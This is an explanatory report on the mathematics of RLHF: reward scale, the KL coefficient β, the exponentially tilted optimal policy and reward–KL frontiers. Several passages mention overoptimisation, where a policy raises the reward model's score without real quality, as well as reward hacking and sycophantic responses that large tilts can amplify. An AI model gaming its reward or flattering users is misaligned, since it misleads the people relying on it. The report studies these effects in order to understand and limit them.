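# Reward scale and the KL coefficient in reinforcement learning from human feedback

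## What do the reward and the KL penalty do in RLHF?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. It became widely known through ChatGPT and is now one stage of the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides it into three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow a user's questions. They then collect human preferences between answers and fit a second network, the reward model, to those preferences. Finally, they train the language model to maximize the reward model's score minus a penalty that grows as the language model departs from its starting point.

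How far the finished model ends up from that starting point depends on the scale of the reward and the size of the penalty. Developers often choose these two numbers separately, but in theory only their ratio matters.

### The policy and the reference model

A user gives a language model some text, called a prompt, and the model produces a response one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one). At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so for each prompt x, the model defines a probability distribution over all possible responses y. In reinforcement learning, this distribution is called a policy and written π(y | x). The policy is the model being trained, and every update changes it.

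The reference model, π_ref, never changes. It is usually a copy of the model from before reinforcement learning began. For InstructGPT, OpenAI's instruction-following version of GPT-3, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues had about 40 contractors write examples of good responses, then fine-tuned GPT-3 on them with supervised learning (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). The resulting model served as both the initial policy and the reference.

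### How comparisons become a score

The reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, r(x, y). Developers usually build it from a language model by adding a small final layer that outputs the score. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) asked labellers to pick the best of four responses rather than score each one, because early experiments showed that people had trouble giving consistent, fine-grained absolute ratings. Ouyang's team had labellers rank between four and nine responses to the same prompt, then broke each ranking into pairs.

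Even on pairs people disagree. The InstructGPT labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. The standard reward model therefore predicts a probability of preference, and it computes that probability from the difference between two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(x, A) − r(x, B))))

This is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the score difference between A and B is the log odds that a labeller prefers A. If the scores are equal, the predicted chance that the labeller prefers A is 50%. If A's score is higher by 1, the chance is 73%, and if it is higher by 2, the chance is 88%. The training loss for each pair is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the labeller's choice. With A ahead by 1, the loss is 0.31 if the labeller chose A and 1.31 if the labeller chose B. Training adjusts the scores to make the average loss small.

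That loss depends only on the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt, so adding the same number to every score for one prompt doesn't change the predicted probabilities. The zero point of a reward model is therefore arbitrary, and developers can choose it. Ouyang and colleagues shifted theirs so that the labellers' own demonstrations scored 0 on average. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, did the same with the human-written summaries in their dataset.

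Multiplying every score by ten keeps the ranking of responses but turns a lead of 1 into a lead of 10, which raises the predicted preference from 73% to more than 99.99%. The comparisons therefore determine a natural scale, log odds, but the scores don't have to stay on it after the reward model is trained. Ziegler's team, for example, rescaled their scores to a variance of 1 before using them.

### Measuring distance in nats

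The penalty needs a measure of how far the policy has moved, and RLHF almost always uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For one prompt it is

KL(π, π_ref) = average, over responses y drawn from π, of ln π(y | x) − ln π_ref(y | x)

Take a prompt with only two possible responses, A and B. The reference model gives each a probability of 0.5, and training has moved the policy to 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B. The divergence is

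0.9 × ln(0.9 / 0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 / 0.5) = 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368

The divergence is in nats because it is calculated with natural logarithms. It would be 0 if the policy had not changed, and ln 2, or 0.693 nats, if the policy always produced A.

The KL divergence depends heavily on the reference model's probabilities. If the reference model had given A a probability of only 0.01, moving to the same 0.9 would give a KL divergence of 3.82 nats, about ten times as much. The divergence is large when the policy makes common what the reference model made rare. Although people call it a distance, it is asymmetric, and swapping the two distributions in the first example gives 0.511 nats instead of 0.368. In RLHF, the average is taken over the policy's own responses.

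Summing over every possible response to a real prompt is infeasible, so, as Lambert describes, the training code samples responses from the policy and takes the difference between each one's log probability under the policy and under the reference model. That difference is a sum over tokens, so it can be large for a long response. In one experiment, Ziegler and colleagues aimed for a divergence of 8 nats on 24-token continuations, or a third of a nat per token. An average log ratio of 8 means that a typical sample is about 3,000 times as probable under the trained policy as under the reference (e⁸ ≈ 2,981).

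### The objective

With these pieces the goal of the last training step fits on one line:

maximise, averaged over prompts: E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π, π_ref)

Here E[r(x, y)] is the expected reward of the policy's responses, and β is a positive number called the KL coefficient. A larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference, which leaves less room to increase the reward. Implementations usually apply the penalty to each response by replacing its reward with r(x, y) − β · ln(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)). The average of this quantity over the policy's responses equals the objective above.

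Go back to the two responses, and let A have a reward of 1 and B a reward of 0. At the reference policy the expected reward is 0.5 and the penalty is nil, so the objective stands at 0.5. Moving to 0.9 and 0.1 raises the expected reward to 0.9 at a cost of 0.368 nats. With β = 0.05 the penalty is 0.018 and the objective rises to 0.882, so the move pays. With β = 2 the penalty is 0.736, the objective falls to 0.164, and the policy would have done better to stay put. (A constant added to both rewards would raise the objective equally for every policy, so the arbitrary zero point does no harm here either.)

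One reason for the KL penalty is that the reward model may not measure everything that matters. Ziegler's team trained a model to continue passages from books in a positive or vividly descriptive style. They asked their labellers about style and relied on the KL term to keep the text coherent and on topic, so the penalty was part of the definition of the task. They wrote that optimising a sentiment score without a constraint would lead the policy to produce incoherent continuations.

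The other main reason for the KL penalty is that a reward model is reliable only on text similar to its training data. A policy that moves far enough from that text will produce responses that score well without being good. Stiennon and colleagues gave this as one of two purposes of their penalty, and Ouyang's team added theirs to limit overoptimisation, which means raising the reward model's score past the point where real quality improves with it.

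The second purpose Stiennon gives for the KL penalty is to keep the policy's responses varied. The penalty is large if the policy puts all its probability on one response, because the divergence then equals minus the log of the probability that the reference gave that response. For a response with a reference probability of 10⁻²⁰, which is not unusual for a few sentences of text, the divergence is 46 nats.

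These reasons have held up well enough that, according to Lambert, most RLHF implementations still use the KL penalty for restraint as of 2026.

### How training pursues the objective

The classic algorithm for this step is proximal policy optimisation (PPO). Schulman, Wolski and colleagues developed it on simulated robots and Atari games in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). In RLHF, the policy writes responses to a batch of prompts, and the reward is the reward model's score minus the KL penalty. Another network predicts this reward, and the advantage is the actual reward minus the prediction. PPO then takes several small gradient steps that make tokens with a positive advantage more probable and tokens with a negative advantage less probable. Once a token's probability has moved in the direction its advantage favours by more than a set fraction since the batch was sampled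 (20% in the paper's best setting), moving it further that way no longer improves the objective.

That last limit is easy to confuse with the KL penalty, but it restrains only a single round of updates, so the policy can still move far from the reference model over many rounds. The KL penalty, whose strength is set by β, pulls the policy back towards the reference model.

### The units of β

The KL penalty is subtracted from the reward, so both must be in the same units. KL divergence is measured in nats, so β must be in units of reward per nat. β is the amount of extra reward that one more nat of divergence must produce to be worthwhile.

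A KL coefficient tells a reader little without the scale of the reward. *REBEL* (2024), a paper on an alternative to PPO, lists a coefficient of 0.05 for its PPO runs on a dataset of Reddit posts and their summaries. If the reward is in raw log odds, as it was for Stiennon's team, each nat of KL divergence subtracts 0.05 log odds from the reward. This is a weak penalty, since a gain of 0.05 log odds raises the chance that a labeller prefers the new response only from 50% to 51.2%. If the reward has a standard deviation of 1, as it did for Ziegler's team, each nat subtracts a twentieth of a standard deviation. Depending on how widely the raw scores spread, that could be a much stronger or much weaker penalty than 0.05 log odds.

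The toy example also shows that β does not describe a run unless the reward scale is given too. If β stays at 0.05 but the rewards of A and B are recorded as 0.01 and 0 instead of 1 and 0, A is still judged the better response. But the move to 0.9 and 0.1 now adds only 0.004 to the expected reward and incurs a penalty of 0.018, so a move that was clearly worth making becomes a net loss.

### Two ways of writing it, and a third to watch for

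The objective is older than RLHF for language models. In *Sequence Tutor*, first posted in 2016, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2017) started from recurrent networks that had learned to produce melodies or the text codes of molecules. They wanted to improve the output with rewards such as the rules of music theory, but hand-written rules miss most of what makes a melody good, and they did not want training to overwrite what the network had learned from real examples. So they maximised reward while penalising KL divergence from the original network. They divided the reward by an adjustable constant c and gave the KL term no coefficient.

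Ziegler and colleagues, who cited this work, left the reward unscaled and multiplied the KL term by a coefficient β, which they either held constant or adjusted with a controller during training. Stiennon's and Ouyang's teams used the same form, which became the usual one.

The Jaques and Ziegler objectives are equivalent. Multiplying the Jaques objective, E[r]/c − KL, by c gives E[r] − c · KL, which is the Ziegler objective with β = c. Because c is positive, the multiplication doesn't change which policy is best. Halving the reward by doubling c therefore changes the problem in the same way as doubling the KL penalty by doubling β.

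Some papers use β for the inverse of the KL coefficient. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) gives the KL term the coefficient 1/β, so a larger β means stronger optimisation and a policy further from the reference. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino, 2026) introduces the usual objective with λ on the KL term, then switches a page later to a β that multiplies the reward.

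| Work | Standard objective as written | Price of one nat, in reward units |
|---|---|---|
| Jaques and colleagues | E[r]/c − KL | c |
| Ziegler and colleagues | E[r] − β · KL | β |
| Shapira and colleagues | E[r] − (1/β) · KL | 1/β |
| Wang and colleagues | E[β · r] − KL | 1/β |

A β of 20 in either of the last two rows is a β of 0.05 in Ziegler's notation.

The PPO paper also has a β. Schulman and colleagues tested a variant that uses a KL penalty instead of clipping, with β fixed at values from 0.3 to 10. That penalty measures distance from the previous round's policy, which changes during training, so those values are no guide to choosing β for a penalty that measures distance from a fixed reference model.

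## Why does the best policy depend only on the reward divided by β?

Multiplying the Jaques objective by c turned it into the Ziegler objective without changing the best policy. The same step works for any rescaling of the reward, and it gives a short proof that the best policy depends only on the ratio of reward to β. A longer proof also gives a formula for the best policy.

### Rescaling the objective

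Suppose a developer multiplies every reward by a positive constant c and leaves β alone. The new objective is

c · E[r] − β · KL(π, π_ref) = c · ( E[r] − (β/c) · KL(π, π_ref) )

The bracket on the right is the original objective with β/c in place of β. Multiplying an objective by a positive c doesn't change which policy is best, so rewards of c · r with coefficient β have the same best policy as rewards of r with coefficient β/c. For example, multiplying the reward by ten at β = 0.2 has the same effect on the best policy as cutting β to 0.02. Raising β to 2 would cancel the change.

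The ratio c/β is the tilt strength, λ. For a given reward model and reference model, it alone fixes the best policy.

This proof doesn't give the form of the best policy, but it assumes very little. A policy that scores higher than another under (c · r, β) also scores higher under (r, β/c), so the two problems rank all policies in the same order. A real network has a fixed number of parameters and can't represent every distribution over responses, so its best achievable policy may be some way from the best policy overall. But the ranking is also the same among the policies the network can represent, so the best of these is the same in both problems.

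The rescaling argument also applies to penalties other than KL. In *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF*, Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026) study a family of penalties that apply a convex function f to the ratio π/π_ref for each response and average the result over the reference model's responses. One choice of f gives the usual KL divergence, and another gives KL with the two distributions swapped. They derive a formula for the best policy under conditions that some penalties in the family, such as total variation distance, don't meet. The rescaling argument covers those penalties too, because it only needs a penalty multiplied by a coefficient.

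Scaling β by c offsets scaling the reward by c only if c is the same for every prompt. The objective is an average over prompts, and a constant factors out of the average only if all the prompts share it. Using a different multiplier for each prompt amounts to using a different β for each prompt, which no single coefficient can undo.

### The formula for the best policy

If the policy can be any distribution at all, it can treat each prompt separately, so it is enough to solve the problem for one prompt. The unknowns are the probabilities π(y), one for each response, and they must add up to 1. The standard tool for maximising under a constraint like this is a Lagrange multiplier: add the constraint to the objective, multiplied by an unknown number μ, and look for the point where every derivative is zero. Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, sets it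 out as follows, apart from the symbol for the multiplier:

L = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) ln(π(y) / π_ref(y)) + μ (1 − Σ π(y))

Changing the probability of a single response y changes L at the rate

r(y) − β ( ln(π(y) / π_ref(y)) + 1 ) − μ

At the optimum this is zero for every response. Solving for the log ratio gives

ln(π(y) / π_ref(y)) = r(y)/β − (μ + β)/β

The last term is the same for all responses. After exponentiating, it becomes a constant factor, and its value has to be whatever makes the probabilities add up to 1. The result, with the prompt put back in, is

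π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) = Σ π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β), summed over all responses

The objective is strictly concave, so it has at most one maximum. The reward and β appear in the formula only as r/β, and with a reward multiplier the exponent becomes λ · r. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) describes the formula as an exponential tilting of the original policy by the reward, and the name "tilt strength" comes from the same idea.

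In the earlier example, the two responses have reference probabilities of 0.5 each and rewards of 1 for A and 0 for B. At β = 2, moving to 0.9 and 0.1 was worse than leaving the policy unchanged, but a smaller move is better than either. The formula gives weights of 0.5 · e^0.5 = 0.824 for A and 0.5 for B, and dividing by their sum gives A a probability of 0.622. The objective is then 0.562, compared with 0.5 for the unchanged policy. Moving to 0.9 would be optimal at β = 0.455.

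The formula is much older than RLHF. Physicists know it as the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution, and Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, traces its use in control theory to work by Kappen in 2005 and Todorov in 2007, which language model researchers later largely rediscovered. He also shows that the calculus is unnecessary. Putting the formula for π* into the definition of KL(π, π*) and rearranging gives, for any policy π,

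E[r] − β · KL(π, π_ref) = β ln Z − β · KL(π, π*)

The first term on the right doesn't depend on the policy. KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when its two distributions are identical, so the objective is highest when π equals π*.

This identity also shows which policy is best for a limited network. *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models* (Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues, 2022) proved that the best policy is the representable one with the smallest KL divergence to π*. The rescaling proof showed only that a limited network has the same best policy under both problems.

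### The log-odds rule

Nobody can compute Z(x) for a real prompt, but dividing the formula for one response by the formula for another cancels it. Taking logarithms leaves

ln(π*(A) / π*(B)) = ln(π_ref(A) / π_ref(B)) + (r(A) − r(B)) / β

Compared with the reference model, the best policy shifts the log odds between two responses by their difference in reward divided by β. If the rewards are equal, the odds between the two responses stay the same, even if both become much more or less likely. A response with zero probability in the reference model keeps zero probability whatever its reward.

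When the reward is in raw log odds of human preference, the best policy at β = 1 multiplies the reference model's odds of A against B by the odds that a labeller prefers A. With a smaller β, the labeller's odds are first raised to the power 1/β. Ouyang and colleagues set β to 0.02 for the version of InstructGPT they trained with only a reward and a KL penalty, so the power is 50. A reward lead of 1, which corresponds to a labeller choosing A 73% of the time, would then multiply A's odds against B by e⁵⁰, or about 5 × 10²¹. A modest preference among labellers therefore becomes a near certainty in the optimal policy, unless the reference model favours B by a comparably large factor.

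The rule also works in reverse. Yu, Xing and Xue (2026), in *EXACT*, write the reward in terms of the policy:

r(x, y) = β ln(π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β ln Z(x)

For any response, the log of the ratio between the optimal policy's probability and the reference model's equals the reward divided by β, plus a constant for each prompt. Direct preference optimisation, which trains on human comparisons without a separate reward model, relies on this relation. An observer with both models could use it to recover the reward divided by β, up to that constant. They couldn't recover the reward itself from the two models alone, because multiplying both the reward and β by ten gives the same optimal policy.

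Other penalties have different rules, though the ratio is still what counts. Wu's team find that the best policy is the reference probability times a function of (r − a)/β, where a is a constant for each prompt that makes the probabilities add up to 1. For the KL divergence with its arguments swapped, the function works out so that

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · β / (a − r(y))

In the two-response example with β = 0.2, this penalty gives A a probability of 0.910, while the usual KL penalty gives 0.993. Multiplying the rewards and β by ten leaves both probabilities unchanged.

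### Very large and very small β

As β grows, r/β shrinks towards zero for every response, so exp(r/β) approaches 1 and the best policy approaches the reference model. Shrinking the rewards towards zero at a fixed β has the same effect.

As β approaches zero, the shift in log odds produced by any difference in reward grows without limit, so the best policy puts nearly all its probability on the highest-scoring response that the reference model can produce. If several responses tie for the highest score, they share the probability in the same proportions as in the reference model. In the toy example, B's probability is already about 2 × 10⁻⁹ at β = 0.05.

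When β = 0, there is no penalty to weigh the reward against, so the reward's scale doesn't affect the optimum. Responses tied for the highest reward can share the probability in any way. Without a penalty, the best policy would give its top response every time, even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse and stress that a better reward model wouldn't prevent it. Developers usually want a model that can produce more than one good answer, but Korbak et al. concede that tasks such as translation may be an exception, since a user may care only about the single best output.

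The formula requires Z(x) to be finite. According to Dymetman, this is true exactly when exp(r/β) has a finite average over the reference model's responses. The average is always finite if there are finitely many responses or the reward has an upper limit. Ouyang's team capped responses at about 1,000 tokens, so their set of possible responses was finite.

If there are infinitely many possible responses and rewards have no upper limit, Z can be infinite, and whether it is may depend on the reward scale. Suppose the fraction of the reference model's responses scoring above t falls off as e⁻ᵗ. Then Z is finite only if β is greater than 1. If the developer doubles the rewards, β has to be greater than 2. When Z is infinite, some policies make the objective arbitrarily high. If the rewards have heavier tails than this, no β is large enough to make Z finite, which matters for overoptimisation.

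### The reference model as a prior

Bayes' rule multiplies a prior belief by the likelihood of the evidence, then rescales the result to add up to 1. This gives the updated belief, or posterior. The formula for π* has the same form. Korbak and colleagues treat the reference model as the prior and exp(r/β) as the likelihood, so the best policy is the posterior.

Their example is a reward equal to the log of the probability that a text is inoffensive. At β = 1, exp(r) is that probability, and the best policy is the reference model's distribution conditioned on the text being inoffensive. If text A has a 0.8 chance of being inoffensive and text B has 0.4, the update doubles A's odds against B. At β = 0.1, the same rewards multiply the odds by 2¹⁰, or 1,024. Ten independent observations would justify that update if each favoured A by two to one. So multiplying the reward by ten is like counting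 the same piece of evidence ten times, and halving it is like giving the evidence half its weight. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) likewise says that a stronger penalty makes the update more modest.

The algebra is exact, but calling the result a posterior is somewhat loose, because Bayes' rule has no adjustable exponent. If the reward is a log likelihood, only β = 1 gives the ordinary posterior, so Fan calls the general formula a "generalized Bayes update" with a pseudo-likelihood. A β of 0.02 then counts the evidence fifty times. Developers may have good reasons to do that, since they want a good assistant rather than a faithful update of a text predictor, but those reasons don't come from Bayes' rule. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their view so far gives limited guidance on choosing settings such as β.

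The Bayesian picture also explains the effect of resets, in which some developers stop training, make the current policy the new reference model, and start again. Each round multiplies the reference by another factor of exp(r/β). If all k rounds reach their optimum, the final policy is the original reference times exp(k · r/β), which is the optimum for a single run with β/k. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) derives this equivalence and tests it. The reward model's scores behaved as expected from the equivalence, but the true reward was significantly higher with resets than with a lower β. Two methods with the same optimum can produce different trained models because they approach it differently and training may stop before reaching it.

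### Changes that β can't undo

Two changes to the reward leave the set of achievable optimal policies the same. Adding a constant for each prompt has no effect, and multiplying the reward by a positive c can be cancelled by multiplying β by c. For the KL penalty, the log-odds rule shows that there are no others, because a change that gives the same policy at some new β has to multiply every difference in reward between two responses to the same prompt by the same factor.

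Changing β can't undo a nonlinear change to the reward, even one that keeps the responses in the same order. Suppose three responses have rewards of 0, 2 and 4, and a developer passes them through the logistic function 1 / (1 + exp(−r)) to keep the values between 0 and 1. The rewards become 0.50, 0.88 and 0.98, so the two gaps, which were equal, are now 0.38 and 0.10. Restoring the original log-odds shifts would require multiplying β by 0.19 for the lower pair and by 0.05 for the upper pair, so no single β works for both. The new reward has its own family of optimal policies, in which the difference between good and very good responses counts for less. Clipping rewards at a maximum value has a similar effect, and gives all responses above the limit the same reward.

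Extra terms in the objective cause a different problem. For the main InstructGPT models, Ouyang and colleagues added a third term:

E[r] − β · KL(π, π_ref) + γ · E[ln π(text)]

The last average is over text from GPT-3's original training data. "Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback" added it because models trained without it got worse at some standard language tests, including the reading tests SQuAD and DROP. The paper set γ, the weight on this average, to 27.8.

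With this term, the formula for π* no longer gives the optimum, but the rescaling argument still applies. Multiplying the reward by ten gives

10 · E[r] − 0.02 · KL + 27.8 · E[ln π(text)] = 10 · ( E[r] − 0.002 · KL + 2.78 · E[ln π(text)] )

Both of the other terms now have a tenth of their former weight relative to the reward. To restore the original problem, the developer has to raise β to 0.2 and γ to 278. Raising only β would restore the balance between the reward and the KL penalty but leave the pretraining term ten times too weak. The run would appear to be correctly rescaled, but the model would probably lose some of the test performance that the pretraining term was there to protect.

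The same goes for any term with its own coefficient, such as a bonus for varied output, and for terms within the reward. If a developer adds a length penalty to the reward model's score, multiplying only the score changes its weight relative to the penalty, and changing β can't correct that.

### Comparing objective values

Multiplying the rewards and β by the same positive number doesn't change the best policy, but it multiplies the objective by that number. In the toy example with β = 0.2, the best policy gives A a probability of 0.993 and the objective is 0.863. If the rewards are 10 and 0 and β is 2, the best policy is the same but the objective is 8.63. Someone who compared the two runs by their objectives alone would think one was ten times as successful as the other.

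Within a single run, the objective is a useful measure of progress. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) recommends it for comparing training methods because it equals a constant minus a multiple of the policy's KL divergence from the optimum. In this report's notation, the constant is β ln Z and the multiplier is β, as in Dymetman's identity. If two policies differ by 0.1 in the objective at β = 0.05, the better one is 2 nats closer to the optimum.

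Dividing the objective by β makes runs with different reward scales comparable, provided that r/β is the same in both. Each run in the example above then gives 4.31. If r/β differs, the runs still aren't comparable after dividing, because ln Z differs too. With the original rewards of 1 and 0, the highest possible objective is 0.562 at β = 2 and 0.863 at β = 0.2. Each policy is optimal for its own β, and the second has the higher value only because its penalty is weaker.

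## How far does doubling the reward move the policy?

When the rewards double or β halves, how far the best policy moves depends on how widely the rewards vary and how strongly the policy is already tilted toward high-reward responses. An example prompt with three possible responses shows both effects.

### An example with three responses

The reference model gives responses A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The reward model scores them 0, 1 and 2, so the most likely response under the reference model has the lowest score.

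In the best policy, each response has a weight equal to its reference probability times exp(r/β). At β = 1 the weights are 0.5, 0.3 × e = 0.815 and 0.2 × e² = 1.478. They add up to 2.793, and dividing by that sum gives probabilities of 0.179, 0.292 and 0.529. C was the least likely response and is now more likely than the other two together. The divergence from the reference is

0.179 × ln(0.179 / 0.5) + 0.292 × ln(0.292 / 0.3) + 0.529 × ln(0.529 / 0.2) = −0.184 − 0.008 + 0.515 = 0.323 nats

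A developer can now double the tilt strength λ by doubling the rewards or by halving β.

| | Starting point | Rewards doubled | β halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards of A, B, C | 0, 1, 2 | 0, 2, 4 | 0, 1, 2 |
| β | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Exponents r/β | 0, 1, 2 | 0, 2, 4 | 0, 2, 4 |
| Weights | 0.5, 0.815, 1.478 | 0.5, 2.217, 10.920 | 0.5, 2.217, 10.920 |
| Probabilities | 0.179, 0.292, 0.529 | 0.037, 0.163, 0.801 | 0.037, 0.163, 0.801 |
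| KL from the reference, in nats | 0.323 | 0.915 | 0.915 |
| Expected reward as recorded | 1.350 | 3.528 | 1.764 |
| Expected reward in the original units | 1.350 | 1.764 | 1.764 |

Both routes give the same exponents, so everything calculated from them is also the same. Only the recorded reward differs, because one developer has changed its units.

The reference model's expected reward is 0.7. The optimal policy for the original reward improves on that by 0.650, and the one for the doubled reward improves on it by 1.064. Doubling the reward scale multiplied the gain by 1.6 and the KL divergence by 2.8.

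### The role of the reward's variance

Those multiples come from how the best policy changes with λ. Under that policy, the log probability of a response y is ln π_ref(y) + λ · r(y) − ln Z. As λ increases, the middle term changes at the rate r(y), and Dymetman notes that ln Z changes at the rate E[r], the expected reward under the current optimum. Each log probability therefore changes at the rate r(y) − E[r], so responses that score above the policy's current average become more likely and those below it become less likely.

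To find the effect on the expected reward, multiply each response's probability by this rate and by its reward, then add up the results. The sum is E[r²] − E[r]², which is the variance:

dE[r]/dλ = variance of the reward under the current optimum

This makes sense, because a policy whose responses all score the same can't raise its expected reward by shifting probability between them. In the example, the variance is 0.610 under the reference model, 0.678 at λ = 0.5, 0.586 at λ = 1 and 0.254 at λ = 2. Raising λ from 0 to 1 therefore adds 0.650 to the expected reward, while raising it from 1 to 2 adds only 0.414.

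Dong, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Region Q Adjoint Matching*, prove the companion result for the KL divergence. They fine-tune policies for control tasks rather than language models, but the mathematics of the tilt is the same:

dKL/dλ = λ × variance of the reward under the current optimum

The right-hand side is never negative, so a larger reward scale can't bring the optimum closer to the reference model. Because of the extra factor of λ, the KL divergence barely rises at first, while the reward starts rising immediately.

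Dividing the first rate by the second cancels the variance and leaves 1/λ, which equals β if the rewards are unscaled. So at the optimum, further divergence increases the reward and the penalty at the same rate, β per nat.

For small λ, the variance has hardly changed from its value under the reference model, σ². The two rates then give

gain in expected reward ≈ λσ²

KL ≈ λ²σ²/2

In the example, doubling the rewards by raising λ from 0.1 to 0.2 roughly doubles the gain, from 0.062 to 0.127, and roughly quadruples the KL divergence, from 0.0031 to 0.0128. *Steered Not Stirred* (2026) likewise finds that multiplying the score used for tilting by a constant multiplies the leading term of the gain by that constant.

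Other properties of the responses also shift. Shapira and colleagues show that, for small λ, the average of any measurable behaviour changes by about λ times its covariance with the reward. Suppose response lengths have a standard deviation of 50 tokens and a correlation of 0.3 with a reward whose standard deviation is 1. At λ = 0.2, responses would become about 3 tokens longer on average, and doubling the reward would increase this to about 6. At larger λ, the shift can change direction. Shapira and colleagues point out that a few sycophantic responses with extremely high rewards can dominate at large λ, even if sycophantic responses score worse on average.

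### Gaussian rewards

The approximations for small λ become exact at every λ if the rewards of the reference model's responses follow a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve. Multiplying a Gaussian density with mean m and variance σ² by exp(λr) gives, after rescaling, another Gaussian with mean m + λσ² and the same variance. The variance never changes, so both rates keep their initial form:

gain in expected reward = λσ²

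KL = λ²σ²/2

Doubling the reward scale exactly doubles the gain, measured in the original units, and exactly quadruples the KL divergence.

Ziegler's team set a target divergence of 8 nats in one experiment. For a reward with a standard deviation of 1, the formula gives λ = 4 at that divergence, or β = 0.25 with unscaled rewards, and a gain of four standard deviations. If the developer doubled the rewards without changing β, the optimum would move to 32 nats and a gain of eight standard deviations.

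The formula for KL is a special case of a result in *Reward Tilting via Semantic Noising* (Karczewski, Blohm and colleagues, 2026). If two jointly Gaussian rewards each tilt the same starting distribution, the KL divergence between the two tilted distributions is half the variance of the difference between the rewards. Setting one reward to zero gives λ²σ²/2.

Their result also gives the divergence between the old optimum and the new one. Doubling the reward from λr to 2λr adds λr, so the new policy's divergence from the old one is λ²σ²/2 nats. The old policy has the same divergence from the reference, but the new policy's divergence from the reference is four times as large. This is because KL divergence behaves here like the square of a distance, and two equal steps in a straight line double the distance and quadruple its square.

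The same rule applies to errors in the reward. Suppose a developer tilts the reference model by an approximate reward that explains 90% of the variance of the exact one. In the Gaussian case, the KL divergence between the resulting policy and the exact optimum is a tenth of the divergence between the exact optimum and the reference model. Doubling both rewards quadruples both divergences, so the ratio stays at a tenth.

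The spread σ is defined per prompt and can differ a great deal between prompts. At λ = 2, the policy moves by 0.5 nats on a prompt with a spread of 0.5 and by 4.5 nats on one with a spread of 1.5. The average reported for a run over these two prompts would be 2.5 nats, with 90% of the total divergence coming from the second prompt.

### The reward–KL frontier

Solving the Gaussian formula for KL gives λ = √(2 · KL)/σ. Putting this into the formula for the gain removes λ altogether:

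gain = σ√(2 · KL)

This is the reward–KL frontier for Gaussian rewards. In general, the frontier is the highest expected reward that any policy can reach at each KL divergence from the reference. Researchers often compare training methods by plotting expected reward against KL divergence. Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*, call these plots reward–KL tradeoff curves. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025), for instance, plots them for trained models by varying the KL coefficient.

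The tilted policies lie on the frontier for any reward distribution, Gaussian or not. Dymetman proves this with an identity. If a policy q has the same expected reward as the tilted policy π*, then

KL(q, π_ref) = KL(q, π*) + KL(π*, π_ref)

The first term on the right is positive unless q and π* are identical, so every other policy with that expected reward is further from the reference.

In the three-response example, a policy could give C half the time and otherwise sample from the reference model. Its probabilities are 0.25, 0.15 and 0.60, and its expected reward is 1.35, the same as that of the optimal policy at λ = 1. Its KL divergence from the reference model is 0.382 nats, compared with 0.323 for the optimal policy. The difference, 0.059 nats, equals its KL divergence from the optimal policy.

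A policy that nearly reaches the frontier must also be close to the tilted policy there. Yang and colleagues show that if a policy's KL divergence from the reference policy is no larger than the tilted policy's, and its expected reward is lower by ε, then its KL divergence from the tilted policy is at most λε nats. At λ = 1, a policy whose expected reward is 0.01 lower is at most 0.01 nats from the tilted policy.

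β does not appear in the definition of the frontier, which depends only on the reference model and the rewards. Changing β, or multiplying the rewards and converting the results back to the original units, moves the optimum along the frontier without shifting the frontier itself. In the example, doubling the reward moves the optimum from 0.323 nats and a gain of 0.650 to 0.915 nats and a gain of 1.064. Both points were available before the change. A developer who finds that a larger reward scale gives a higher expected reward has found a different point on the same curve, and could have reached it by lowering β. (The curve describes the reward model's score, and real quality may fall along it while the score rises.)

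The slope of the frontier at the optimum is 1/λ, so the curve flattens as λ grows. Reward rises at a rate of 1 per nat of KL at λ = 1 and 0.5 per nat at λ = 2.

Some developers may prefer to fix the KL divergence and let that determine β. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) formulates the problem this way, with λ chosen so that the tilted policy uses all of a KL budget. The reward scale then has no effect on the best policy, because doubling the rewards also doubles the β that meets the budget.

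Best-of-n sampling has no KL coefficient and also avoids the question of scale. It draws n responses from the reference model and keeps the one with the highest reward. Multiplying the rewards by ten doesn't change which response that is, so the strength of the optimization depends only on n. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, proves under mild conditions that the KL divergence of best-of-n from the reference model is at most ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.84 nats for n = 16. With Gaussian rewards, the best of 16 responses averages 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, about 92% of the 1.92 that is the greatest gain possible at 1.84 nats.

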